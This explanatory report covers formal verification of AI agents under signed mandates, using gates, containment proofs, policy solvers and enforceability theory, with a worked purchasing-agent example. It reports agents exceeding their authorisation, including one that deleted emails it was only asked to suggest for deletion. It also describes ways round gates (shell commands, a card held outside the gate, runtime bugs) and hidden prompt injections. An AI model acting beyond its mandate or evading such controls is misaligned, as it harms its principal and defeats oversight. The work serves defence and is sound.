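# What formal verification of constraints guarantees about autonomous agents acting under mandates

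## What is a mandate, and what does it mean to prove that an agent stays within it?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation, called the principal, without waiting for approval of each step. Most such agents today are language models connected to tools, which are programs that let the model do things like send an email, search a database or pay an invoice. A principal usually wants the agent to have only some of these powers, so it grants the agent a mandate, which is a limited authority that sets out what the agent may do, within which constraints, for how long and for whom. A constraint is a condition that the agent's actions must meet to stay within the mandate, such as "Spend no more than €500 on any one order".

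*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its vocabulary from the American Law Institute, which describes agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the task. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) includes the principal's power to take that authority back in its definition of a mandate, and distinguishes it from the power to switch the agent off. For example, a software vendor may run an agent and be able to switch it off while a customer holds the mandate.

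Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, which is a set of constraints written in a formal language. Verifying an agent under a mandate is appealing because it would guarantee that the agent never acts outside its authority, whatever it decides to do. How useful that guarantee is to the principal is harder to say, and depends a good deal on what the mandate looks like when written out in full.

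### The Mandato model

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes one such design. Mandato is a gate, a program between an agent and its tools that allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect. It works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The tool servers accept connections only from the gate, so the agent cannot bypass it. Racioppi modelled the mandate on the contract of the same name in Italian civil law, hoping that lawyers and auditors could read it as easily as engineers can.

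A mandate in this model has eight parts, written M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ). The id is a unique identifier, P is the principal, and A is the agent. Σ is the scope, the set of things the agent may do. Γ is the set of conditions on the context, such as the time of day or a declared purpose. V is the period of validity, D is the policy on passing authority to other agents, and σ is the principal's digital signature over the other seven parts.

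Most of a mandate's content is in its scope, which consists of grants. Each grant has the form g = (τ, Π, κ, q), where τ is a tool, Π is a set of constraints on the parameters the agent passes to that tool, κ is the oversight class (auto, confirm or forbid), and q is an optional quota, such as a limit on total payments. Racioppi limited the language for parameter constraints to equality, fixed lists, number ranges, identifier prefixes and the presence or absence of a field, so that every check finishes quickly and can be explained in one line.

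When the agent proposes a tool call, the gate looks for an admissible grant. A grant is admissible if the signatures are valid, the call falls within V and Γ, the tool matches, every parameter constraint holds and the quota is not exhausted. If the gate finds an admissible grant of class auto, it permits the call. If the class is confirm, it escalates, holding the call until a human decides. In all other cases, such as an expired mandate, an unknown tool or a bad signature, it denies the call. The gate makes these decisions without a language model.

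An agent may pass on some of its authority if D allows it, but it may not broaden that authority. A sub-mandate's scope and validity period must lie within those of its parent. It must keep all of the parent's conditions, though it may add more, and any call that needed human confirmation under the parent must still need it under the sub-mandate. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reaches the same rule from a different problem, the theft of passwords and keys that agents use. There too, a human signs a mandate that lists permitted services and actions and an expiry date, and a sub-mandate must be a subset of its parent. Payment systems also use signed mandates, as in AP2's *agent authorization* specification.

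Neither Racioppi nor Ganesan had a finished system to report on. Racioppi calls Mandato "a system under construction" and plans measurements but has no results yet. One target is for the gate to add a delay of no more than 5 per cent of a tool's median running time in 95 of 100 calls that need no human. Machine-checked proofs that sub-mandates can only narrow are also future work. Mandato is useful here as a clear statement of what a mandate contains, but it provides no evidence yet about how well such a gate performs.

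### A purchasing agent with a spending limit

A firm might have an agent buy its office supplies under a mandate that lets it order from approved suppliers until 30 June 2027, spending at most €500 per order and €2,000 per calendar month. In Mandato's terms, a single grant can express this mandate. Its tool is the ordering function, its parameter constraints cover the category, supplier and amount, its oversight class is auto, and its quota sets the monthly limit.

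To turn this into a specification, we number the orders that take effect as 1, 2, 3 and so on. Order i has a category cᵢ, a supplier sᵢ, an amount aᵢ in euros and a date dᵢ. K is the list of categories that count as office supplies, and S is the list of approved suppliers (∈ means "is a member of"). The total the agent has spent in the calendar month of dᵢ before it places order i is tᵢ.

| Constraint | Formula |
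|---|---|
| Office supplies only | cᵢ ∈ K |
| Approved suppliers only | sᵢ ∈ S |
| At most €500 an order | 0 < aᵢ ≤ 500 |
| At most €2,000 a calendar month | tᵢ + aᵢ ≤ 2000 |
| Until the end date | dᵢ ≤ 30 June 2027 |

A trace is the sequence of actions an agent takes, with the states in which it takes them. Here the actions are the orders and the state is the running total tᵢ. A trace complies if it meets every constraint in the specification, so all five formulas must hold at every order. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) define compliance the same way for agents in banks and hospitals in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, where a single step that fails any condition makes the whole trace non-compliant.

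Suppose that in March 2027 the agent orders paper and toner, both in K, from suppliers A and B, both in S.

| Order | Date | Supplier | Spent before, tᵢ | Amount, aᵢ | tᵢ + aᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | A | 0 | 480 | 480 |
| 2 | 9 March | B | 480 | 500 | 980 |
| 3 | 16 March | A | 980 | 450 | 1,430 |
| 4 | 23 March | B | 1,430 | 500 | 1,930 |
| 5 | 30 March | A | 1,930 | 90 | 2,020 |

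The first four orders make a permitted trace. No amount is above 500, every date is in range, and the total reaches 1,930. The fifth order makes the trace forbidden because it raises the total to 1,930 + 90 = 2,020. That order is the smallest of the five and would be permitted on its own. It would also comply if placed two days later, on 1 April, when the running total resets to zero. Anyone who checked the orders one at a time, without the state, would miss the violation.

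The fifth order also shows an ambiguity in Mandato's admissibility rule. On 30 March the firm's quota still has €70 in it, so it is "not exhausted", and a gate that applied the rule literally would allow the €90 order. The formula tᵢ + aᵢ ≤ 2000 excludes that reading because it adds the proposed order to the earlier ones. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation as an open design point. If the purchasing agent gives two helpers a sub-mandate each, both with a €2,000 monthly quota, neither sub-mandate is wider than the parent, but the helpers could spend €4,000 between them unless they share one counter.

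### Proof and testing

Checking a trace by hand shows only whether that trace stays within the mandate, but the firm wants to know whether every trace the agent might produce does. People usually test software by running it many times and watching what it does.

Zhang and colleagues did this on a large scale, with 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. They ran four models on the tasks in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent did something its principal had not authorised in 19.2 per cent of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5 per cent for the best combination of model and harness to 26.6 per cent for the worst. The test environment deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so these figures measure what agents do when only their own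 reading of the instructions restrains them.

The result is a strong reason to want a gate, but it is only a rate for those models on those tasks. Even a rate of zero would not have shown what would happen on the next run. Dijkstra (1972) made the general point in *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, calling testing effective at showing the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

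There are exceptions, as Hillel Wayne notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a program has a finite set of possible inputs, one can try them all. The €500 limit can be tested this way if the ordering tool accepts amounts up to €1,000 in whole cents, because a computer can quickly check all 100,000 cases. The monthly limit is much harder to test exhaustively because it depends on sequences of orders. Four orders in a row allow 10²⁰ combinations of amounts, even if the dates are fixed.

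Formal verification gets past this by reasoning about all the cases together. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *formal verification* defines it as a systematic process that uses mathematical reasoning and proof to verify that a system satisfies its desired properties, behaviour or specification. *Formal verification*, an overview of the field from the engineering society IEEE, adds that the guarantee holds within the assumptions of a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system. This condition matters most in practice. So for an agent, formal verification means proving that every trace the model allows meets the specification.

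The proof for the monthly limit is by induction, and it assumes that the gate allows an order only if tᵢ + aᵢ ≤ 2000. At the start of a month the total is 0, which is within the limit. If the total is within the limit before an order, it is still within the limit afterwards, because a blocked order leaves the total unchanged and an allowed order brings it to tᵢ + aᵢ, which the gate has checked is at most 2000. The limit therefore holds after any number of orders. The proof doesn't require listing the traces or knowing why the agent placed the orders.

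Proofs of this kind can be simple. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran their budgets, includes a very similar one for a program that caps how much an agent can use, and describes the result as "integer bookkeeping under the stated assumptions". Those assumptions still need to be checked, including one about refunds. When a call uses less than the amount reserved for it, the program returns the difference, calculated from a charge the operator supplies. If that charge is wrong and the refund is too large, the proof no longer applies.

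Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, rank guarantees by how many situations they cover. Empirical guarantees cover the inputs that someone tried, distributional ones cover inputs drawn from an assumed distribution, and universal ones cover every action the agent could possibly propose. The 19.2 per cent is empirical and the induction is universal, but only for the gate's own ledger. If the agent also has the firm's credit card number and a web browser, the firm's bill can exceed €2,000 while the ledger total stays under that limit.

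### Three claims to keep apart

Suppose the firm has its proof and the ledger is accurate. The proof shows only that the purchasing agent keeps its constraints. But a finance director who hears that the agent is "verified" could think that the constraints match what the firm meant, or that the agent buys well.

Whether the constraints match what the firm meant is a separate question, and a simple misunderstanding can cause a mismatch. Suppose the firm meant its €2,000 limit to cover all the money leaving its bank account, but whoever wrote the specification took aᵢ to be the price before tax. Four orders at €500 each comply, but with value added tax at 20 per cent the firm pays €2,400. Every formula still holds, and the proof is correct. A specification error is a difference like this between the specification and what the principal meant or needed.

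A verifier cannot find such an error because the principal's wishes are not among its inputs. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The paper's benchmark contains 182 examples in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, in which the formal contract and the plain-English requirement disagree. All 182 pass verification because the benchmark was designed that way, so it shows that such mismatches can happen but doesn't measure how often. Ambiguity in ordinary language makes them easy to produce. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list, which could mean "keep one copy of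 each number" or "drop every number that appears more than once".

Decision quality is how well an agent's choices serve the principal, compared with the other choices open to it. If A sells a toner cartridge for €320 and B sells the same one for €500, an agent that orders from B is fully compliant but wastes €180. Racioppi concedes that in Mandato "constraints bound authority, not judgment". An agent can also make a sensible choice that it has no authority to make. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and finds that it has already archived some and deleted others. The deleted emails were promotions, and she lost nothing important.

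Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, similarly distinguish whether an action follows the rules from whether it does what the user wanted. The first has a yes-or-no answer that anyone can confirm later from the accounts. The second, they argue, can only be estimated, because nobody can observe what the user had in mind. They conclude that systems should report the two results separately and use the word "verified" only for the rules. That seems right, but "what the user wanted" covers both the tax mistake and the overpriced toner, which the firm would have to deal with differently. It can correct the tax mistake by changing the definition of aᵢ and proving the limit again, but the agent would still overpay for toner under the corrected specification.

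## How can compliance be proved when the agent's reasoning cannot be analysed?

The induction for the monthly limit relied only on the gate's check, so it holds even if the agent is careless or hostile. When people cannot analyse the language model's reasoning, they can leave the model out of the proof and reason only about the gate, which is ordinary software that a verifier can read line by line.

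Moon and Varshney develop this idea into a general method they call containment verification. They leave the model out because every safety method that works on the model itself depends on an unverifiable property of its learned behaviour. Safety training, for example, helps only if it changes what the model does in every situation, and researchers have built models with hidden bad behaviour that survived it. Moon and Varshney compare their method to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control fails, whatever the cause.

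### Treating the agent as a source of arbitrary actions

The method starts from a fixed list of the actions an agent can propose, with the type of each value they contain. For the purchasing agent, the list could have a single entry, order(c, s, a), which contains a category, a supplier and an amount in euros. The date should come from the gate's clock, because the agent could supply a false one.

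The verifier treats the agent as a procedure that may return any action of the listed types. Moon and Varshney do this in Dafny by declaring a method that returns an action and giving it no body. Dafny has no code to inspect, so it must treat every action of the right type as a possible result, and the proof must hold for all of them. This is called "havoc" semantics.

Formal verification catches problems that testers easily overlook. Suppose the gate's programmer checked aᵢ ≤ 500 and tᵢ + aᵢ ≤ 2000 but forgot 0 < aᵢ. An order for minus €1,000 would pass both checks and reduce a total of €1,930 to €930, which frees another €1,000 of the month's limit. A sensible purchasing agent would never propose such an order, so tests with real agents would probably miss the mistake. The verifier covers negative amounts too, and it rejects the proof until the programmer adds the missing check.

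Moon and Varshney define the agent as any function from everything that has happened so far to the next action. This includes agents that remember every earlier order, plan many orders ahead, or obey instructions a stranger has hidden in a supplier's web page. The definition also covers agents that choose partly at random, because fixing the outcomes of the random choices turns such an agent into a function of this kind.

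### The abstract machine and the concrete machine

A state machine has a set of states, a starting state and a rule that gives the possible next states and events for each state and action. An event is what is visible outside the machine, such as an order going to a supplier. When the gate blocks an action, the machine produces an event with no effect, so every action has some outcome.

Containment verification uses two of these machines. The abstract machine represents the policy as simply as possible, and the concrete machine describes how the gate works. For the monthly limit within one calendar month, the abstract machine's state is a single number *t*, the total the agent has spent in euros. Given an order for *a* euros, the machine places the order and moves to *t* + *a* if 0 < *a* and *t* + *a* ≤ 2000. Otherwise it does nothing.

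A programmer might instead build the real gate to store the remaining budget r in cents, starting at 200,000, and convert each amount a to cents. If 0 < 100a ≤ r, the gate sends the order and subtracts 100a from r. Otherwise it blocks the order. This code never computes t + a, so someone has to show that it enforces the same limit.

To do that, they first define which states and events of the two machines correspond. Here t corresponds to r if r = 200,000 − 100t, and an order for a euros corresponds to an order for 100a cents. Each machine also has a safety condition that must hold after any order. In the abstract machine, the total t must be at most 2,000, and in the concrete machine, r must not be negative. The gate refines the abstract machine if three conditions hold.

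| Condition | What it requires | For the monthly limit |
|---|---|---|
| R1, matching start | The two starting states correspond | t = 0 and r = 200,000 |
| R2, matching steps | From corresponding states, whatever the gate does with an action, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action with a corresponding event, and the new states correspond again | 100a ≤ r exactly when t + a ≤ 2000, and after an order r − 100a = 200,000 − 100(t + a) |
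| R3, safety carries over | If the abstract step meets its safety condition, the gate's step meets its own | If t + a ≤ 2000, then r − 100a ≥ 0 |

After the first four March orders, t is 1,930 and r is 7,000 cents. The fifth order is for €90, or 9,000 cents, and both machines block it.

A faulty gate would fail at R2. Suppose the programmer had written the test as r > 0, following the literal wording of Mandato's rule that a quota need only be "not exhausted". With 7,000 cents left, that gate would send the 9,000-cent order. The abstract machine does nothing when it gets the same order at t = 1,930, so it has no step that matches sending it. The proof would fail in Dafny, and the firm would learn of the mistake before the agent bought anything.

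### The soundness theorem

Moon and Varshney's theorem assumes that the abstract machine meets its safety condition at every step, for every possible sequence of actions, and that the concrete machine refines the abstract one. If both assumptions are true, the concrete machine meets its own safety condition at every step, regardless of what chooses the actions.

To prove this, take any agent and any trace it produces with the real gate. By R1, the two machines start in corresponding states. When the gate responds to the agent's first action, R2 guarantees that the abstract machine can take a step on the same action, with a corresponding event, and that the two machines end in corresponding states. R2 therefore applies again to the second action, and so on. This gives a complete abstract trace with exactly the actions the agent chose. The abstract machine is safe for every sequence of actions,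 so it is safe for this one, and by R3, so is each step of the real gate.

The induction works because R2 restores the condition it started from. If a step could leave the machines in states that did not correspond, the argument would cover only the first order. Because the first premise covers all sequences of actions, nobody has to predict which one the agent will choose.

Using two machines takes more work than the short induction for the monthly limit, but it lets an auditor read the abstract machine without reading the gate's code. It also means that if a programmer later changes how the gate stores the budget, the abstract proof remains valid and only the refinement needs proving again.

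The theorem concerns events in the concrete machine, but the firm cares about money leaving its bank account. Moon and Varshney connect the two by assuming that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the gate and appears in the model as an event. They call this assumption effect exclusivity. It fails if the agent also has the firm's credit card number, because the agent can then spend money without going through the gate.

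### What Moon and Varshney verified

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. A PocketFlow workflow is a graph in which each node does some work and emits an action. A loop then follows the arrow labelled with that action to the next node. They verified this loop for an interface with four types of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside a set workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list and take no more than a set number of steps.

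Moon and Varshney built a pipeline in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, the machines and the proofs, which Dafny then checked. Dafny rejects invalid proofs, so the models' unreliability does little harm there. A bad specification is more dangerous because it can still pass Dafny's check. A model that has seen the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code does, and any code satisfies a description of itself. Moon and Varshney therefore withheld the code from the step that writes the safety property.

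The pipeline also tests each specification before the final proof. It weakens the supporting proof, or inserts a plausible mistake into it, and checks that Dafny rejects the result. These tests are useful but incomplete, since one specification passed them even though it contained a constraint that nothing in the workflow could violate.

Four runs covered two test workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that language models process), so most of the effort went into writing the specifications and proofs.

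Moon and Varshney believe this is the first proof of its kind for an agent framework, though it is a small one. Frameworks in commercial use have many more types of action and more complicated code for handling them, and each type adds cases to the proof. Moon and Varshney describe interfaces with dozens of action types as the real engineering test. The result shows that the method works from start to finish, but gives little idea of how much work it would take to apply it to a large company's agent.

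### What still has to be trusted

The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for a proof to apply to the running system. In containment verification, it has five main parts.

| Trusted part | What it means for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| The policy on the gate's events | The formulas must express the limits the firm wants |
| The correspondence between the two machines | r = 200,000 − 100t must be the right way to relate the gate's budget to the total spent |
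| Effect exclusivity | The agent must have no way to spend money except through the gate |
| The code that passes actions to the gate | It must turn the model's output into a well-formed order(c, s, a) |
| Dafny's verifier and compiler | The verifier must accept only valid proofs, and the compiler must translate the verified code into Python correctly |

The limit holds even if the code that passes actions to the gate misreads them. If it reads "€50" as "€500", the firm gets the wrong order, but the gate still checks that order against the limit. The guarantee does depend on the compiler, because the proof covers the concrete machine, while the program that runs is the Python that Dafny generates from the verified code. Moon and Varshney tested that Python with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones. These tests are good evidence that the translation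 is correct, but they don't prove it.

The trusted base does not include the model, training, prompts or strategy, so the firm could replace its purchasing agent's model and keep the same proof.

The guarantee therefore does not weaken as models become more capable. A more capable agent may find a sequence of orders that no weaker agent would have thought of, but the proof already covered that sequence. Moon and Varshney conclude that an agent can defeat a verified gate only where the running code differs from the specification or the specification leaves something out.

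They also argue that this remaining assumption, that the running code matches the specification, does not weaken as agents become more capable. This is less convincing, because although the code does not change when the model does, a more capable agent is better at finding bugs in the operating system or the Python runtime, which the proof leaves out. The theorem still holds against such an agent, but the trusted base may be less secure. Moon and Varshney recommend running the gate inside a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on its computer, and they note that a recently disclosed flaw in Linux had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

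### The problem with a shell command

The guarantee also depends on how narrow the list of actions is. Suppose the firm adds shell(x), which runs any text x as a command on the computer, to its purchasing agent's list. Engineers often give agents this power because it is useful. The agent can now bypass the gate by using a command to send an order straight to a supplier's website, and the gate's ledger will still show €1,930 because it doesn't record that order.

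The theorem still holds for this system, but the event it covers is now "the agent ran a shell command", and a policy on that event does not limit spending. To restore the limit, the gate would have to determine everything a command will do from its text, which no program can do for every possible command. Moon and Varshney advise keeping the list narrow, since an agent cannot succeed at an action it has no way to issue.

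AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, has tried another solution with Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that runs shell commands and Python code through its own interpreters (Help Net Security, *Strands Box*, 2026). It can check what a command tries to do as it runs, instead of accepting or refusing the whole command. For instance, a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a customer file, whether it read the file through a shell command or a Python script. A rule would have no effect on files to which the user has given the agent direct access, because the policy engine does not monitor them.

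This approach requires a larger trusted base. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that interpreters are complex code and that a bug in them could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS wrote them in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and relies on testing and other validation to find remaining bugs. PocketFlow's verified loop does much less but is much easier to trust.

### Searching a policy for a counterexample

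Even a perfect gate can enforce a flawed policy. As departments such as legal and finance add rules, it can become hard to tell what the rules allow in combination. A second method of verification therefore analyses the policy itself. It translates the rules into a logical formula and uses a program called a solver to search for a request that the policy would allow but shouldn't.

Suppose the firm's rules already allow office supplies from approved suppliers up to €500, and then the IT department adds a rule that allows printer parts from supplier A up to €800. The finance director wants to know whether the agent can now place any order above €500. The solver looks for values of c, s and a that make this formula true:

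[(c ∈ K and s ∈ S and 0 < a ≤ 500) or (c = printer parts and s = A and 0 < a ≤ 800)] and a > 500

The office-supplies rule cannot yield a counterexample, because no number is both at most 500 and greater than 500. The printer-parts rule can, so the solver returns one, such as an order for printer parts from A at €600. The director sees a specific order that the policy would allow, which is easier to act on than a warning that the rules are inconsistent.

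The firm could then add a rule that forbids every order above €500 and overrides the others. The formula now also requires a ≤ 500, which contradicts a > 500 whatever the category or supplier, so no solution exists. The solver finds this contradiction in the inequalities, so its result is a proof that covers every amount at once.

The usual tools for this are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine a search through the "and"s and "or"s in a formula with special procedures for things like arithmetic. AWS uses one in Zelkova, the engine behind a service that analyses who can access which resources in a customer's account. Sometimes a solver finds neither a counterexample nor a proof. AWS explains that a sound system may then report that the result is undetermined, but must never assert something it cannot prove. Simple policy languages make inconclusive results less likely,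 which is another reason to restrict constraints to number ranges and fixed lists, as Racioppi did.

Like containment verification, the solver assumes that the agent might request anything, so its answer doesn't depend on whether the purchasing agent would ever request €600 of printer parts. But the solver examines only the policy. Its answer is true of the running system only if the gate enforces the policy correctly and the agent cannot bypass the gate.

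### Cedar and rules about the past

AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for access policies, with this kind of analysis in mind. AWS uses it in AgentCore, its platform for running agents, where a gateway blocks every tool call unless a policy allows it. AWS argues that this can work at scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. Amazon announced the feature in December 2025 with the example of a rule that blocks refunds above $1,000. AWS told VentureBeat that it put the policy outside the agent because attackers can subvert an agent's reasoning with hidden instructions. Google released a verifier for its own policy language, CEL, in August 2026.

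A standard Cedar policy checks only the current request, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. This is enough to enforce the purchasing agent's €500 limit but not its monthly limit, which depends on earlier orders. AWS therefore created Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to the history of a session. One example rule in AWS's documentation allows an agent to transfer money to an account only if the agent has checked that account's balance within the past hour.

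A window such as "the past hour" moves forward with the clock, but the firm's limit resets on the first of each month. The agent's €90 order on 1 April would therefore meet the firm's limit, but a limit of €2,000 in any 31 days would still count all four March orders and block it. Windows tied to fixed dates and times were still planned when InfoQ (2026) covered Dogwood's release in August.

Rules about the past are also harder to enforce correctly, because the gate's program has to evaluate them over a growing list of events. *LEANGUARD* (2026) addresses this with a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its policy language has operators such as ONCE, for something that happened within a time window, and SINCE, for something that has remained true since another event.

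The proof stores the history with the newest event first, so moving forward through the list means moving back in time. "This happened at some point in the past" then becomes "this eventually happens along the list", which an existing Lean treatment of temporal logic already defines precisely. The main theorem is that, for every rule and every history, the program returns "true" exactly when the rule is true under that definition. The proof then extends this result to the gate's whole decision to admit or refuse an action. A rule in this language can also depend on several events together, as a monthly total would require.

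Policy analysis with a solver can show that the firm's rules never allow an order above €500, but it cannot show that the gate applies those rules as written. In related work on its own products, AWS uses Lean to prove the correctness of the policy language in AgentCore, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*.

### VeriGuard, AgentSpec and CaMeL

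Moon and Varshney compare their work with three research systems from 2025 that also put a check between the agent and its actions. One of them, VeriGuard, by Miculicich and colleagues, uses a language model to write a policy as program code, then verifies that code against a specification before the agent runs. The proof covers only the policy code, so the guarantee still depends on trusting the software that calls the code and carries out the decision.

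AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues, gives users a small language for writing rules that a monitor enforces while the agent works. A rule might block any order the agent proposes above a set amount. This can prevent many violations, but it comes with no proof that the monitor catches them all.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, protects an agent against instructions hidden in the material it reads. It runs the agent's plan in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. If a supplier's bank details came from an unknown sender's email, the interpreter can stop the agent from paying into that account, even if the amount is within the limit. The protection comes from the design of the interpreter, whose code Debenedetti and colleagues did not formally verify.

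### AWS Greenlight

Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview in December 2026, combines several of these techniques. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents, procedures and records of earlier tool calls. The rules are written in Dogwood, and Greenlight translates them into Lean for checking, as DonanımHaber's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak* explains. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight looks for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a new rule, staff can see which past calls it would have blocked. Strands Box or the AgentCore gateway then enforces the rules on each call, which AWS estimates adds a few tens of milliseconds.

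Greenlight can also check whether combinations of calls would break a rule. In InfoCom's *Shawn Bice, VP of AI Services AWS* (2026), Bice, the AWS vice-president responsible for the service, gave the example of an airline's agent that may cancel, change and issue tickets but must never leave a passenger without a way to travel. Each action is usually harmless, but the agent might cancel a ticket and then find that every other flight is full. Greenlight searches the possible combinations for such a sequence and shows it to the developers as a counterexample. If there is none, Bice considers that a mathematical proof that the agent stays within its limits.

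AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, has made very strong claims for the result. He told the company's annual conference that agents using Greenlight "never break their specified rules", in the wording of ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. He also said that the mathematics leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". Bice was more careful, telling Computertrends that the proof holds only for the policies and the system that the organisation has specified and modelled, and that each organisation has to decide for itself which outcomes matter.

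The two statements are compatible if one reads "specified" strictly. A gate that blocks every forbidden call stops the agent from breaking the rules through that gate, as long as the trusted base works. Garman's remark about misinterpretation is harder to defend. A language model turns the company's ordinary sentences into formal rules, and as DonanımHaber points out, their meaning can change in the process, which would be a specification error. Greenlight shows people its proposals in plain language so they can notice such errors, but that check depends on their attention.

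Garman's main argument for the service was that an agent with an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step would get through 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 35 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is nearer 37 per cent). This is a fair warning about long tasks if errors are independent and any one of them spoils the task. But the calculation covers every kind of error, and Greenlight can remove only those that break a rule. It could not have stopped the order for overpriced toner, which broke no rule.

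## Which constraints can be guaranteed at all?

A gate can enforce the €500 limit because the order itself contains everything the check needs. The firm might also want to guarantee, for example, that the goods arrive or that the agent deals only with reputable suppliers. Whether a gate can do this depends mostly on the logical form of the rule.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property, such as staying within a spending limit, is a condition whose violation always shows at a definite point in a trace. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as the delivery of an order.

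Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made these ideas precise in the 1980s. Let P be the set of traces that satisfy a rule. Traces can be infinite, because some systems have no fixed end. P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning with no continuation in P. P is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation in P.

The five March orders are a bad prefix for the monthly limit because they add up to €2,020, and no later order can undo the overspending. The rule "every order arrives" has no bad prefixes. If the paper ordered on 2 March hasn't come by the 30th, it could still come on the 31st, so no finite trace can show a violation.

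Many rules combine safety and liveness. In "Every order costs at most €500 and arrives", the price limit is the safety part and arrival is the liveness part. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker note in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that any property of traces can be split this way.

### What blocking can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a policy, as firewalls and the security parts of operating systems do. It shows that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

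A monitor has access only to the execution it is monitoring. Suppose the firm is planning redundancies and doesn't want suppliers to guess this from its orders. Whether the March orders reveal the plan depends on what the agent would have ordered if no redundancies were planned, and the March trace doesn't contain that information.

A monitor must also base its decisions only on the steps taken so far. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will repair it. Finally, if a monitor rejects an execution, it must do so after a finite number of steps. A rule that can be enforced within all three restrictions is a safety property.

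The delivery rule fails because there is never a moment when the gate should act. While the firm is waiting for its paper, the trace so far is still acceptable. The gate could prevent undelivered orders by blocking every order, but then the firm would get no paper.

Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. "Every order arrives within 14 days" is irreversibly violated once 14 days pass without delivery. Schneider notes that guaranteed access to a shared resource likewise becomes a safety property once the policy sets a maximum waiting time. But a gate still can't enforce the delivery deadline, because it can't stop time from passing. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for enforcement but not sufficient. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's analysis by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The passage of time is in the second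 group, so a monitor can only report a late delivery.

Schneider's result also implies that several monitors running together enforce all their policies at once, so the firm could build a separate gate for each constraint and still have every guarantee.

### Holding an action back

Ligatti and colleagues asked what a monitor could do if it had more options than allowing an action or stopping the program. They judged monitors by whether they were sound, meaning that the actions that take effect always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that the monitor preserves executions that already obey it.

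Their more powerful monitors, called edit automata, can suppress an action and insert it again later. Suppose the firm requires the agent to follow every payment with a confirmation to the accounts department. This requirement isn't a safety property, because the agent can always send a missing confirmation later. An edit automaton can still enforce it by holding each payment until the agent issues the confirmation and then releasing both, so a payment the agent never confirms doesn't go out.

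*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows why this fails for a gate that must decide on each payment immediately and cannot reverse it. Consider two traces, one in which the agent pays and then confirms, and another in which it pays and never confirms. The traces are identical when the agent proposes the payment. If the gate allows the payment, the second trace breaks the rule, and if the gate blocks it, the gate interferes with the first trace, which was compliant.

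A firm could still queue payments, since a payment that hasn't been sent doesn't need to be undone. But this works only when nothing else depends on the payment. If the agent needs the bank's receipt number to write its confirmation, it can't write the confirmation while the payment is in the queue.

Reversing the order of events is often easier. "Pay only for goods that have already arrived" is a safety property, and a gate with a reliable record of deliveries can enforce it. The supplier has to accept payment on delivery, and the goods may still never come, but the firm won't have paid for them.

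### The main theorem and its proof

Ray's main theorem establishes exactly which constraints a gate can guarantee when it decides on each action before the action takes effect. The gate knows which actions have already taken effect, and it can store data and keep counters. It may also get answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as "does this email contain personal data?" The theorem assumes these answers are always correct. A good prefix is a finite trace that contains no violation yet.

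By the theorem, a deterministic gate can soundly and transparently enforce a policy that permits at least one trace if and only if the policy is a safety property and a program of the gate's type can recognise the policy's good prefixes.

One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the recogniser on the actions that have taken effect so far. When the agent proposes another action, the gate checks whether the trace would still be a good prefix with that action added, and blocks the action if not. The resulting trace never contains a bad prefix, so the gate is sound. Every prefix of a compliant trace is good, so the gate never interferes with such a trace, which makes it transparent.

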